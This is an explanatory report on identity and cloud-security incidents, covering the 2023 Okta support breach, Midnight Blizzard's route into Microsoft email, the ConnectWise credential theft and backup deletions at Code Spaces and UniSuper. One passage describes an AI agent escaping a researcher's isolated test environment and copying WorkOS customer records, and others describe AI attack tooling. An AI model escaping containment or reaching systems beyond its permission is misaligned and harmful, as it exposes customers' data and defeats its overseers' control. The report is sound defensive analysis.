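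A diagram of accounts and permissions would have shown no connection between the support account and a customer's administrators. An engineer would have found the connection only by also checking which credentials each system stored, including any stored by accident. Okta recommended that customers remove tokens from recordings before sending them, but this relied on each administrator remembering, and administrators at security companies sent recordings with live tokens. A filter on the upload page would have been more dependable.

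In late November Okta announced that the intruders had taken more than it first thought. According to CS Hub's *IOTW*, Okta's staff recreated the reports that the intruders had run in the support system and noticed that one of the stolen reports was larger than their own copy. The intruders had run it without a filter, so it listed every user of the support system. According to Security Affairs, they ran it on 28 September, their first day of access.

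For 99.6 per cent of the people listed (nearly 97 per cent according to KrebsOnSecurity), the report gave only a name and an email address. Outsiders could still use the list to find whom to approach at thousands of companies, and Okta said that 6 per cent of its customers let administrators log in without multi-factor authentication. Customers in Okta's two most restricted US government environments were not on the list, because they used a different support system that the intruders never reached.

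### How Okta's log searches missed the downloads

1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, a day after the intruders got in. Okta did not disable the stolen account until 17 October.

Okta's investigators had been searching the support system's logs for most of that time. When someone opens a file from within a support case, the system logs one type of event, linked to that file. The intruders had used a separate page that listed files directly, which produced a different type of event with a different record number. The investigators looked for access to cases and then at the log entries tied to those cases, so for 14 days they missed the downloads, even though the logs had recorded them.

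1Password's staff ran into the same problem. According to the company's internal *Security Incident report* (2023), Okta's logs indicated that the support engineer had not opened the file until after the attack. 1Password's staff then confirmed that downloading a file from a case left a log entry, and concluded that nobody at Okta could have taken the file before the attack. But they had tested only one of the two ways to reach a file. Their leading theory became malware on their employee's laptop, although a scan found nothing.

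By 3 October, BeyondTrust had ruled out its own systems as the source of the breach and told Okta that Okta's support organisation was probably compromised. On 13 October it gave Okta a network address that the attacker had used. Okta could search by that address for events of any type, and on 16 October it found the stolen account.

Bradbury defended the delay in The Record's *Okta defends 2-week gap in response to identity token theft*. He said Okta had begun investigating immediately and had suspected malware or phishing at 1Password, because those were the two most common causes of stolen session tokens it saw. That was a reasonable first guess, but it became much less plausible on 2 October, when a second customer reported a hijacked administrator session soon after sending the same kind of file to the same support desk. Either case alone could have been the customer's own mistake, but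 together they suggested a shared cause.

The companies also give different accounts of when they met. Bradbury lists several meetings with 1Password and BeyondTrust between 2 and 11 October, but BeyondTrust's timeline shows no meeting with Okta's security team before 11 October.

Disabling the account did not end the attack. On 17 October Okta cancelled the tokens in all the files it knew the intruders had opened. The next day it discovered that its copy of the logs lacked the intruders' final hours of access, and on 19 October it found more stolen files and cancelled their tokens. The attack on Cloudflare came on 18 October, between the two rounds of cancellations. Okta has not said that Cloudflare's file was one of those it found late, but the dates are consistent with that.

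### What the three customers noticed

| | 1Password | BeyondTrust | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the attack | 29 September | 2 October | 18 October |
| First sign | An email about a report that the employee had not requested | Alerts from its own monitoring software | Its own monitoring, over 24 hours before Okta's warning |
| What the intruders managed to do | Change and activate a link to a second identity provider, and request a list of administrators | Create a false application identity | Compromise two employees' accounts in Okta |
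| What held | Okta refused access to the employee's personal dashboard | A rule admitting only company-managed devices to the administrators' console, and a fresh login check for the main dashboard | Cloudflare's own access controls around its production systems |

1Password discovered the intrusion partly by luck. The intruders' last recorded action was to request a list of administrators, which sent an email to the employee whose session they were using. Without that email, the company might have learned of the intrusion much later. Some of the intruders' other actions, such as looking through user groups, left no log entries.

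The link to a second identity provider was the more serious change, since it could have let the attacker back in after the stolen session ended. The attacker tried to log in through it on 2 October, but 1Password had removed it. Canahuati (2023) reported in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* that the attacker had accessed no user data.

BeyondTrust's managed-device rule kept the intruders out of Okta's console, the website where administrators normally work, because the stolen session token did not give them a managed device. But the rule covered only the console, so the intruders switched to Okta's API, where the token alone was enough, and created an account named like BeyondTrust's existing service accounts. Staff disabled the account before anyone could use it. They monitored for activity that a thief would find hard to avoid, such as an administrator working from Malaysia with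 no record of having logged in there.

BeyondTrust's rules were settings in the same Okta tenant, so they might have failed if the attacker had held a more powerful session or the company's staff had responded more slowly. Cloudflare was less exposed because it ran its own access controls in front of its production systems, and a change in Okta would not have removed them. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) say in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that these controls let the company contain the attack before it reached customer data.

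BeyondTrust and Cloudflare sell the kinds of product they credit with stopping the intruders, and all three companies employ security specialists. The other two victims have not published accounts. An ordinary company whose administrator's session was stolen would probably have done worse.

### Cloudflare's second intrusion

The intruders had obtained credentials for other systems, and four of these still worked when Zaman and colleagues wrote in October that Cloudflare had acted in time to prevent a lasting foothold.

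*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, explains that Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of credentials exposed in the Okta breach. It missed one access token and three application identities because staff mistakenly believed they were unused. An intruder began trying them on 14 November.

The token let the intruder reach the systems that hosted Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. One of the service accounts had administrative access to the bug tracker. The intruder read 202 wiki pages and 36 bug reports, including material on replacing credentials, bypassing multi-factor authentication, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. They also created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep their access if Cloudflare closed the first account.

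By 22 November the intruder had installed a remote-control program on the server. They viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 source code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Most of the 76 concerned backups, remote access, or how Cloudflare managed its global network and checked identities. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies had left its network, but treated them as stolen.

On 23 November, nine days after the first probing, the intruder added an application's account to an administrators' group. An automated alert reached the security team two minutes later, and staff disabled the account 35 minutes after that. The account had been an administrator of the fault list throughout, but nothing had flagged its use. An alert triggered by new administrators will not detect the theft of an existing administrator's account.

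The damage was limited to those systems. The intruder tried Okta again and was refused, and also failed to get into the build system, the alerting system and a server for a new data centre in São Paulo. Prince and colleagues found no evidence that the intruder had reached the global network, customer databases or AI models. They credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys with containing the attack. It was probably just as important that the old credentials carried only the permissions of the programs they belonged to.

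The clean-up still took a lot of work. Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and restarted every machine in its global network. It also sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers and replaced it, even though they found no sign of intrusion.

### Contractors and help desks

An intruder had already exploited Okta's support arrangements in January 2022, by taking control of a computer used by a support engineer at Sitel, an outside contractor. Okta (2022) reports that the intruder had control for 25 minutes and opened two customers' tenants through a support application, but failed to reset any logins, change any settings or impersonate a customer's user. Okta had first warned that up to 366 customers might be affected, which was the number whose tenants Sitel's support engineers had opened over five days. The figure gives an idea of how many customers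 one contractor's staff could reach in an ordinary week. Okta ended the contract and took over managing the devices that outside support staff use.

In the summer of 2023, several American companies told Okta that callers had asked their own help desks to reset the multi-factor authentication on a super administrator's account. The callers seemed to have the password already, or some other way past it. Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) reports that those who succeeded used the account to promote other accounts, reset other administrators' logins and, in some cases, remove the requirement for a second factor. They also connected their own identity provider to the victim's tenant, as the SolarWinds attackers had done in Microsoft's cloud, and used it to log in as other employees.

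The help desk could reset the logins of the people who controlled the login system, so this kind of attack required no software failure. Okta advised customers to bar ordinary help-desk staff from resetting administrators' logins, to check callers' identities by sight, and to require two-party authorisation for temporary access to powerful roles.

### The attack on MGM Resorts

The casino companies Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts were among the victims. An Okta spokesperson confirmed this in TechTarget's *Okta* and described MGM as the fifth customer hit in the campaign.

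MGM Resorts (2023) told investors that, after detecting the attack in September, it had shut down its own systems, which disrupted its hotels and casinos. It estimated that the attack reduced its earnings from those properties by about $100 million and led to less than $10 million of one-off costs for consultants and lawyers. It expected its insurance to cover the losses. The criminals had taken personal details of some customers who had dealt with it before March 2019, including driving licence numbers and, for a smaller group, passport or Social Security numbers. MGM did not believe they had obtained passwords or payment card details.

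The account of how far the intruders got comes mainly from the intruders themselves, AlphV, a criminal group that extorts companies by encrypting their files. AlphV claimed to have held super administrator privileges in MGM's Okta tenant and global administrator rights in its Microsoft cloud tenant. The group also said, according to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, that it kept both after MGM shut down the servers linking its network to Okta, and that it then encrypted more than 100 of the company's server hosts. MGM mentioned neither the roles nor the encryption in its filing. Okta told Cybersecurity Dive that nobody had breached its own systems. That is compatible with AlphV's claims, because a super administrator controls the customer's tenant, not Okta's own systems.

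If AlphV's account is true, the intruders controlled MGM's logins and its cloud servers at the same time, and the company's first attempt to cut them off left both kinds of control in place. But AlphV was demanding money, so it had good reason to exaggerate its control. The $100 million figure is better established, though it includes the costs of both the attack and MGM's own shutdown, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from losing control of the login system.

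### Attacks on login services in 2026

After the 2023 breach, Okta blocked personal Google profiles on its staff's browsers and added protections for customers. One makes administrators log in again if their session moves to a different network, which would have hindered the attackers who used stolen tokens on other networks. Okta also introduced administrator roles that last only as long as a task requires, and extra login checks before high-impact changes. These protections are less effective against callers who persuade a help desk to give them a valid login.

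Such calls still worked three years later. SC Media's *Health-ISAC warns of ShinyHunters’ increasing attacks on healthcare SSO accounts* (2026) describes a July warning from Health-ISAC, which shares security information among healthcare organisations. A criminal group called ShinyHunters was using phone calls and fake messages to take over employees' Okta, Microsoft and Google single sign-on accounts. The group could then use the page that lists an employee's applications to open connected services, such as Microsoft 365 or the sales database Salesforce, and copy data for extortion. Recent victims included the medical device maker Medtronic.

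These attacks did not require an administrator role. Health-ISAC advised help desks never to reset a login during the call requesting it, and to confirm the request through a separate channel, which the caller would then also need to control.

AI developers have had similar weaknesses. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to get from OpenAI's public help forum to an internal code repository in under 72 hours. They combined a flaw in the forum's software with a weakness in OpenAI's login system and took over several employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. The research was authorised, and OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after the report. As at Okta, a system for helping users led to accounts with much greater access.

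In October 2026 WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, suffered a breach that no person had intended. *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose logins WorkOS protects. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes the breach to an AI agent that escaped from a security researcher's isolated test environment. The researcher was running cybersecurity tests with ARTEX, a tool for AI-driven attacks. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that criminals had also adopted the tool very quickly.

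The agent found an internal WorkOS tool for looking up customers, which WorkOS had mistakenly left open to the internet. The tool accepted a predictable credential meant only for software development. The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. An employee noticed the unusual activity only after the copying had finished. In its first public statement, WorkOS described an AI-assisted attack and pointed to reports of hostile groups using AI tools. It learned the real cause when the researcher came forward with evidence that matched its logs. The researcher said they had deleted the data and shared it with nobody.

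The exposed records held contact details, account histories, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls and support conversations. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reported no evidence that the agent had reached the production login service. The Okta intruders had not entered the production service through the support system either, so the more important difference was probably what the two systems stored. WorkOS listed no session tokens or passwords among the exposed data, so the agent gained no direct way into customers' tenants. The records could still have helped a human caller deceive a help desk, because mentioning a real colleague and last week's support conversation makes a caller much more convincing.

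## Midnight Blizzard, 2024: from an old test tenant to Microsoft's corporate email

On 12 January 2024 Microsoft's security staff discovered that intruders had been reading the company's corporate email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments identify it as the SVR, the Russian intelligence service behind the SolarWinds campaign. The intruders guessed a password in a tenant that Microsoft had once used for testing, and from there gained permission to open mailboxes in its main corporate tenant. Microsoft's account of the attack involves no forged tokens.

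### From a guessed password to the mailboxes

Microsoft published an outline of the attack later that month. It has five steps:

1. The intruders tried common passwords on a small number of accounts in the test tenant. One account had no multi-factor authentication, so a correct guess was enough to log in.
2. From there they took over an old test application that had "elevated access" to the corporate tenant.
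3. They created new applications of their own.
4. They created a new user in the corporate tenant and used it to consent to the new applications, which let those applications operate there.
5. They used the old test application to grant the new ones a permission that opens mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The new applications then logged in and collected email.

The intruders tried only a few passwords on each account to avoid triggering lockouts. They also sent their traffic through home internet connections that ordinary people were using at the same time. The IP addresses changed so often that Microsoft considered it useless to search for known bad ones.

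Microsoft notes that attackers use extra applications to hide their activity and to keep their access if they lose the first account. This may explain why the attacker took steps 3 to 5 despite already controlling a powerful application.

### How an application in one tenant gets authority in another

An application that works across several Microsoft tenants is registered in its home tenant, and the registration holds its credentials. Each other tenant that admits the application creates a local account for it, called a service principal, which holds its permissions in that tenant. Robbins (2024) explains in *Microsoft Breach*, an analysis for the security company SpecterOps, that a credential stored with the registration also works for logging in as the service principal.

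Administrators of the tenant that admits the application therefore decide what it may do, while administrators of its home tenant decide who can log in as it. Software suppliers depend on this arrangement because it lets a backup company, for example, serve thousands of customers through one registration. Robbins mentions Okta as a supplier whose application legitimately needs very powerful permissions.

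At some point, Microsoft had added the test application to its corporate tenant and given it such permissions. After that, anyone who could add a credential to the application's registration in the test tenant could use those permissions in the corporate tenant. The corporate tenant's rules for staff logins did not stop the intruders, because they signed in as an application.

The label "test" described the tenant's purpose and may well have been accurate about the data stored there, which would explain why nobody protected the accounts more carefully. The dangerous permission was recorded in the corporate tenant, so someone who inspected only the test tenant might have found nothing worth stealing.

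The connection was also hard to see from the corporate side. According to Robbins, Microsoft's administration website at the time listed the applications that held permissions, but did not show the permissions' names or each application's home tenant. To find these, an administrator had to look through the data the website sent to the browser. Robbins also warns that permission names can mislead. One permission that sounds like control over the whole directory does not let an application grant permissions, while another with a plainer name lets an application grant itself any permission.

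### Two reconstructions of the missing permissions

Microsoft did not publish the test application's exact permissions. Robbins and the cloud security company Wiz each tried to work them out from Microsoft's wording, and the table lists their inferences.

| | SpecterOps (Robbins) | Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions the test application already held | Most likely one, to grant any permission to any application | Possibly four, to create users, appoint administrators, create applications and grant permissions to applications |
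| The new user | Needed no special privileges to give consent | A global administrator |
| Purpose of the user's consent | To create service principals for the new applications in the corporate tenant | To approve the mailbox permission as well |
| Home of the new applications | The test tenant or another tenant that the intruders controlled | Assumed to be the test tenant, where monitoring was probably weaker |

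Wiz and Robbins disagree mainly about whether the new user had to be an administrator. Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* argues that the mailbox permission requires an administrator's approval, so the intruders must have made their new user an administrator, and the test application must have been able to assign that role. Robbins points to Microsoft's statement that the intruders used the test application itself to grant the permission. An application that can do this bypasses the consent process, so an ordinary user would have been enough. The test application could also have given itself permission to create that user.

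Robbins's version needs fewer assumptions and fits Microsoft's sentence better, but it is still an inference, and Robbins lists several administrator roles that would have worked equally well. Wiz acknowledges that significant pieces are missing from the public account and that it assumed some details for a demonstration.

The disagreement would matter to anyone cleaning up after such an attack, because in Wiz's version there is an extra administrator account to find and remove. It makes little difference to how far the intruders could have gone, because in both reconstructions the test application has permission to grant permissions, which makes it a root of authority. Robbins concludes that the intruders had "complete, unmitigated control" of the corporate tenant, although the only use Microsoft describes in its outline is collecting email.

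If that is right, some of the people who ran the test tenant could also control Microsoft's corporate tenant. Robbins names five standard administrator roles that let a user add credentials to any application in a tenant, and an application's designated owner can add them to that application. A count of the corporate tenant's administrators would have missed the people with this access in the test tenant. An employee with one of the five roles there could have followed the SVR's route from step 2.

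### What the intruders took

The intrusion had lasted about seven weeks, since late November 2023. Microsoft announced on 19 January that the group had entered a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts and copied some emails and attachments. The accounts belonged to senior leaders and to employees in security, legal and other departments. The intruders seemed to be looking first for what Microsoft knew about them.

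In March 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the group was using information from the stolen email to try to gain further access, and had reached some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the messages contained passwords or other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. In April CISA announced that the group had also taken correspondence between US federal agencies and Microsoft. CISA ordered the affected agencies to work out what the messages contained and to replace any exposed credentials.

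As at Okta, people had put credentials in a system that wasn't designed to hold them, in this case email. Microsoft could delete the malicious applications, but the attackers could still use each secret in the stolen email until its owner replaced it.

Microsoft found the intruders' activity by reviewing logs of Exchange Web Services, an interface through which programs read mailboxes, and by using what it knew about the group's habits. The logs belonged to the tenant that the intruders could probably have taken over completely, but Microsoft's account mentions no tampering with them. The logs survived because the intruders left them alone. As in the SolarWinds campaign, the intruders may have had little need to interfere with them. Microsoft also had better logs than many of its customers had until recently, because it had made this kind of logging more widely available only the year before.

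### Microsoft's clean-up

Microsoft wrote that if the same team set up the test tenant today, mandatory policies would ensure that it had multi-factor authentication. Those policies protect new tenants, but the weakness was in an old one. In September 2024 the company reported that it had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications. It also reported that it had introduced a system that creates test tenants with secure settings and a limited lifetime.

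Deleting an unused tenant permanently closes any route through it, so the clean-up is worthwhile even where nobody knows whether a route existed. But the totals are a poor measure of the remaining risk. One application that can grant permissions is more dangerous than many idle ones that can't, and it is just as dangerous if staff use it every day. A better measure would be the number of applications registered in other tenants that can still grant permissions in the corporate tenant.

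Microsoft had described the general problem in an earlier warning about the same Russian group, which had reached many organisations through the administrator rights they had given to IT service providers. Often neither side checked these rights or removed them when the work ended.

Wiz argues that multi-factor authentication on every account could have prevented the attack. Multi-factor authentication would probably have blocked the login with the guessed password, but not two campaigns in autumn 2026 that started with stolen application credentials.

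### One ConnectWise credential and 173 tenants

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' IT. Its Cloud Backup service, formerly called SkyKick, copies customers' Microsoft 365 data so they can restore it later. In October 2026 attackers obtained the backup application's credential.

The credential had broad permissions, because a backup application needs to read everything it copies and to write data back when it restores. The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that the permissions covered mailboxes, files and Teams chats. The security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised logins in 173 tenants, all within about two and a half hours on 15 October. The attackers moved to a new tenant every few seconds, in numerical order, so they were probably running a script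 with a list of targets.

That figure counts only the tenants where Huntress confirmed a login. The true number may be higher because the credential worked in every tenant that had the application enabled. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's figure of "more than 2,250 tenants", which the attackers reached at 2,900 login attempts per minute. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, describes these as attempts, so 2,250 is not a count of victims.

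No customer could have prevented the theft. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) explains that the credential was stored in ConnectWise's own tenant and that the logins involved no user, device or request for a second factor. A customer could have noticed that the application was logging in from a commercial hosting company's address instead of its usual Microsoft network. Disabling the application helped where cancelling users' sessions did not, although tokens already issued kept working for up to 90 minutes.

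In at least one tenant, the attackers also used a second ConnectWise application, one for managing Microsoft Teams, to give that same application the global administrator role. They then added credentials to two other applications there, according to The Hacker News. One was a service provider's management tool, which may have had access to that provider's other clients. The other was Huntress's security product. After entering through a supplier's software, the attackers could now log in as one of the safeguards meant to catch them, with whatever permissions it had.

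Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, the AI tool also involved in the WorkOS breach. Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft made the connection by matching internet addresses ConnectWise had published with addresses from its own investigations. ConnectWise cautiously accepted the attribution, saying that a China-aligned group "appears" to have been responsible.

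The group also guessed passwords on a large scale. It made more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October alone, but nearly 98 per cent of the activity ended with the target account locked, according to Greig. Locking an account after repeated failures is an old, simple defence that worked well here, but it does not stop an attacker who already has a valid application credential.

### The cost of shutting the backup service down

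ConnectWise suspended Cloud Backup, along with a security monitoring service and a tool for managing users. This was probably the right decision, but it deprived customers of several safeguards at once. For more than a week, they could neither make new backups through Cloud Backup nor restore old ones. Meanwhile, some of them were checking whether an intruder with permission to alter their email and files had left a way back in.

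According to ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026), the existing backup archives were encrypted and isolated, and the company found no sign that anyone had compromised them. If so, the archives survived the loss of the application that made them.

The company reset every account and credential in the affected environment on 19 October. It began restoring the service with a new application on 28 October and finished on 19 November. Each customer's backups stayed off until an administrator authorised the new application in that customer's tenant. This was slow, but it prevented the old application's permissions from passing automatically to its replacement.

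The new application has no stored secret for an attacker to copy. Instead, Microsoft's login service issues it short-lived tokens through a trust relationship that ConnectWise set up in advance. This would make the same theft much harder. However, ConnectWise notes that administrators' authorisations still determine what the application can access, and a backup service needs broad access. An attacker who took over the trusted systems, or an employee who could change which systems the application trusts, might still be able to use the application in every customer's tenant.

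If its supplier offered the choice, a customer could reduce that risk by authorising one application to copy data and another to restore it, and enabling the second only when needed. A thief who stole the copying application's credential could then read the customer's email but not alter it. Microsoft recommends a related measure for other kinds of application, limiting each one to the mailboxes it needs.

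### Stolen credentials at managed service providers

In early November the security company Todyl reported a second campaign, which it attributed to a lone attacker with stolen application credentials. Jones (2026) reports in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* that the attacker tried to log in as 45 applications at about 18 organisations and succeeded with at least 33. This gave access to 27 organisations, including the managed service providers' clients in sectors such as energy, government and transport. The attacker searched 25 tenants, downloaded 81 files and opened about 2,300 mailbox items.

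One would expect the increase from 18 organisations to 27 when a provider's applications also hold permissions in its clients' tenants. Such a client may have had good passwords, hardware keys for every employee and no stolen credentials of its own.

The attacker did less damage than so much access could have allowed, but Todyl described the attempts as still under way. Its researchers believe that the attacker had assembled the collection of credentials before 1 November, and they did not regard the campaign as a traditional supply chain attack. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes one way to build such a collection, in which attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub, a code-sharing website, for application credentials that people had published there. The lone attacker may have found the credentials another way.

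The three cases call for different precautions. Microsoft owned both the test tenant and the corporate tenant, so it could have found the connection and removed it without asking anyone. A ConnectWise customer could see that it had given a backup application access, but could not inspect how the supplier stored the credential. A service provider's client may have to ask the provider which applications have access to the client's tenant, who can log in as those applications, and whether anyone still needs them.

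## Code Spaces and UniSuper: whether backups survive the account they protect

ConnectWise found no sign that the theft of its Cloud Backup credential in October 2026 had compromised the stored backups. In June 2014, an intruder took over the cloud account of Code Spaces, a company that stored source code for programmers, at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The intruder deleted so much in 12 hours that the company closed. In 2024, Google mistakenly deleted a large part of the computer systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. UniSuper had backups that the deletion did not affect, and it recovered.

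### What the intruder deleted at Code Spaces

The blogger Dissent (2014) preserved Code Spaces' closing notice in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand*. The attack began on 17 June with a flood of internet traffic to the company's servers. Code Spaces then found messages in its Amazon cloud console. When staff wrote to the email address in the messages, the intruder demanded a large fee to stop the flood.

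The intruder did not have the private keys needed to log in to the servers, so at first the company believed its machines were untouched. But anyone with enough permissions in the console can delete a server without logging in to it. Code Spaces changed its passwords, but the intruder had already created several spare logins. When the intruder noticed the attempt to lock them out, they started deleting things.

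By the time the company regained control, it had lost every disk snapshot, storage area and machine image (a template for rebuilding a server), as well as the disks that held its databases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Code Spaces Demise Exposes Cloud Security Failings* reported that the intruder had deleted most of the customers' data. According to the notice, however, all the Git repositories and some in the older Subversion format survived, though their backups were gone.

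The notice also lists "offsite backups" among the losses. It does not give their location, but the intruder evidently had access to them. Code Spaces blamed its closure on the cost of responding to the attack, the refunds it expected to pay and the damage to its credibility. It had no reason to suspect a current or former employee, and the notice does not explain how the intruder first got in.

### What Google deleted at UniSuper

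UniSuper had replaced two data centres in Melbourne with private clouds, groups of servers that Google reserves for one customer. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google's staff set one of them up in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. The system therefore set a one-year term and automatically deleted the private cloud when the year ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google sent warnings only before deletions that a customer had requested.

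UniSuper's other private clouds and its Google account were unaffected, but UniSuper and Google still had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. IT Brew (2024) reports that UniSuper had restored all its services by 15 May.

In the first public explanation, a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) reported that it had kept duplicate systems in "two geographies" and that the deletion had removed both. Google later described a single private cloud spread over two zones of one region. The duplicates were probably closer together than the joint statement suggested, although a greater distance would not have helped.

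The two accounts also differ on which backups made the recovery possible. The joint statement credits backups with "an additional service provider". Google credits backups in its own storage service, in the same region as the deleted systems, together with third-party backup software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), a newsletter article published before Google's account, concluded that UniSuper would have lost all its data at Google without the outside backup. That conclusion now looks doubtful. Google has an interest in mentioning its own storage, but UniSuper's website refers readers to Google's account as a clarification. Neither company has published how much data came from each source.

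### Another place and another authority

The table sets out who could delete each copy. The third column is partly inference, because neither company has published its permissions.

| Copy | Location | Who could delete it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Spaces' snapshots | Amazon's cloud | Anyone in control of the company's Amazon account | Lost |
| Code Spaces' "offsite" backups | Not published | Apparently the same person | Partly or wholly lost |
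| UniSuper's duplicate systems | A second zone of the same Google region | Google, and UniSuper's administrators | Lost |
| UniSuper's backups in Google's storage service | The same region as the deleted systems | Google, and UniSuper's administrators | Survived |
| UniSuper's backups with the additional provider | Not published | The other provider, and whoever ran UniSuper's account there | Survived |

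A copy stored elsewhere protects against fires, floods and power cuts, but not against someone with permission to delete both copies or an automatic process that treats them as one item.

The backups in Google's storage were in the same region and under the same provider as the private cloud, but they survived because the faulty deletion applied only to the private cloud. An intruder with full control of UniSuper's Google account could probably have deleted both, much as the intruder at Code Spaces deleted one type of storage after another. An accident usually stops after one action, whereas an attacker can keep using every permission available. UniSuper's recovery is therefore good evidence that these backups could withstand a provider's mistake, but only weak evidence of protection against a hostile administrator.

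The outside backups would have been more likely to survive such an administrator if staff did not use the same single sign-on for both providers. They would also have remained available if Google had blocked the fund's account, as it blocked the hosting company Railway's in May 2026. But each extra copy adds a risk of theft. For an AI company, keeping a second copy of a model's weights with another provider makes loss less likely but theft more likely, and theft may be the worse outcome.

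### Storage that blocks deletion

A company can also keep its backups with one provider and ask that provider to block deletion for a fixed period. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes how this works for single files. The service records a date with each stored file and rejects any request to permanently delete that version before then. A user can upload a new file under the same name, but the old version stays. An ordinary delete command only adds a marker that hides the file, so all of a victim's files may still exist even if the folder looks empty.

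The lock has two modes. In governance mode, anyone with a special permission can override it. Amazon's console includes the override request automatically, so an administrator with that permission can delete locked data with a click. This mode might not have helped Code Spaces much, because an intruder with full control of an account can usually grant themselves the permission.

In compliance mode, no user can delete the file early or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, the account's most powerful login. Users with the right permission can still lengthen the period. Amazon offers a similar lock for vaults, its stores of backups. Compliance mode for a vault takes effect after a grace period of at least 72 hours, during which the customer can still remove the lock. Amazon says that after this grace period, even it cannot alter the lock or delete the backups in the vault.

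In compliance mode, a customer who mistakenly sets a backup to last forever cannot delete it once the grace period ends, and keeps paying to store it. Still, backups in this mode would very likely have survived the 12-hour attack on Code Spaces.

### Ways around the lock

Closing the account defeats the lock in either mode. AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days, then deletes its backups despite the lock if nobody has reopened it. Large customers group their accounts into an organisation run from one management account. AWS's *Close an account created in Account Factory* explains that someone using the management account can close the others without logging in to each one as its root user. AWS lets a customer close only 10 per cent of these accounts in any 30 days, which would slow an attacker trying to close them all, but the attacker might need to close only one to destroy the backups.

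Ninety days is much better than 12 hours. However, if an account belongs to an organisation, AWS requires the request to reopen it to come from the management account, so a victim who has lost control of the management account must regain it first.

Reopening an account also requires the customer to pay any outstanding balance. Amazon's documentation of the two locks does not cover what happens when a customer stops paying, so a lock may not outlast a long default. An employee who controls the company's payments may therefore have some power over its backups, even without an administrator role.

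Someone could also make an encrypted backup useless without deleting it, by destroying its only key. In the sample settings that AWS publishes for a locked vault, the key belongs to the same account as the vault. The lock protects the vault and its backups, but AWS does not document any such protection for the key. Amazon does describe a milder problem: a user who disables a machine image prevents anyone from restoring a server from it, even if the image is in a locked vault. An administrator can undo that by enabling the image again, but a destroyed key cannot be recovered, so a company should put its backup keys under a different authority from the systems they protect.

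The locks also protect future backups less well than existing ones. When files are locked individually, a period set on a new file overrides the default for its storage area, so a program that should lock each file for a year could start locking them for a day. A customer can set a minimum period as a separate rule, but an administrator may be able to change that rule. A vault in compliance mode offers more protection because the customer can set a minimum that nobody can lower once the grace period ends. That minimum is optional in most set-ups. The vault also rejects backups with a shorter lock period, so an attacker could use the minimum to make new backups fail.

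Suppose a company keeps each backup for 30 days. An intruder can quietly stop the nightly backup and wait 31 days for every good copy to expire, even if the copies are locked against early deletion. Somebody outside the main administrators' control needs to check that new backups are still arriving and that staff can restore from them. Outside copies of an AI company's audit logs need the same checks.

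### Recovering a backup without the main account

A locked backup is of little use to a company that cannot log in to the account where it is stored. In June 2025, AWS introduced multi-party approval for its "logically air-gapped" vaults, which it isolates with permissions rather than by physically disconnecting them. AWS (2025) said it did this because a single insider, or a thief with one administrator's credentials, could potentially get around its earlier protections.

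AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends setting it up in a second organisation used only for recovery. The process runs as follows:

1. An administrator creates the recovery organisation and gives it its own copy of IAM Identity Center, Amazon's single sign-on service.
2. The administrator invites an approval team. According to AWS, it must have between 3 and 20 members, and at least two must approve each request.
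3. The administrator shares the team with the main account, whose administrator links the vault to it, and with a recovery account in the new organisation.
4. If the company loses its main account, someone in the recovery account asks for access to the vault.
5. The team members receive an email, log in to an approval website through IAM Identity Center, and vote.
6. If enough of them approve, an access point to the vault appears in the recovery account. It holds no data of its own, so nobody can use it to change or delete the backups, but staff can restore from it.

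An administrator of the main account cannot detach the team from the vault without the team's approval. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* states that changes to the team also need its approval. This prevents the problem in the fictional company's deployment gate, where the administrator could replace the reviewers.

The protection this gives depends on the login system. In a basic set-up, AWS connects the feature to the company's existing IAM Identity Center. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to log in as two approvers and cast both votes. The recommended second organisation avoids this risk, unless the company connects both organisations to the same Okta or Microsoft tenant.

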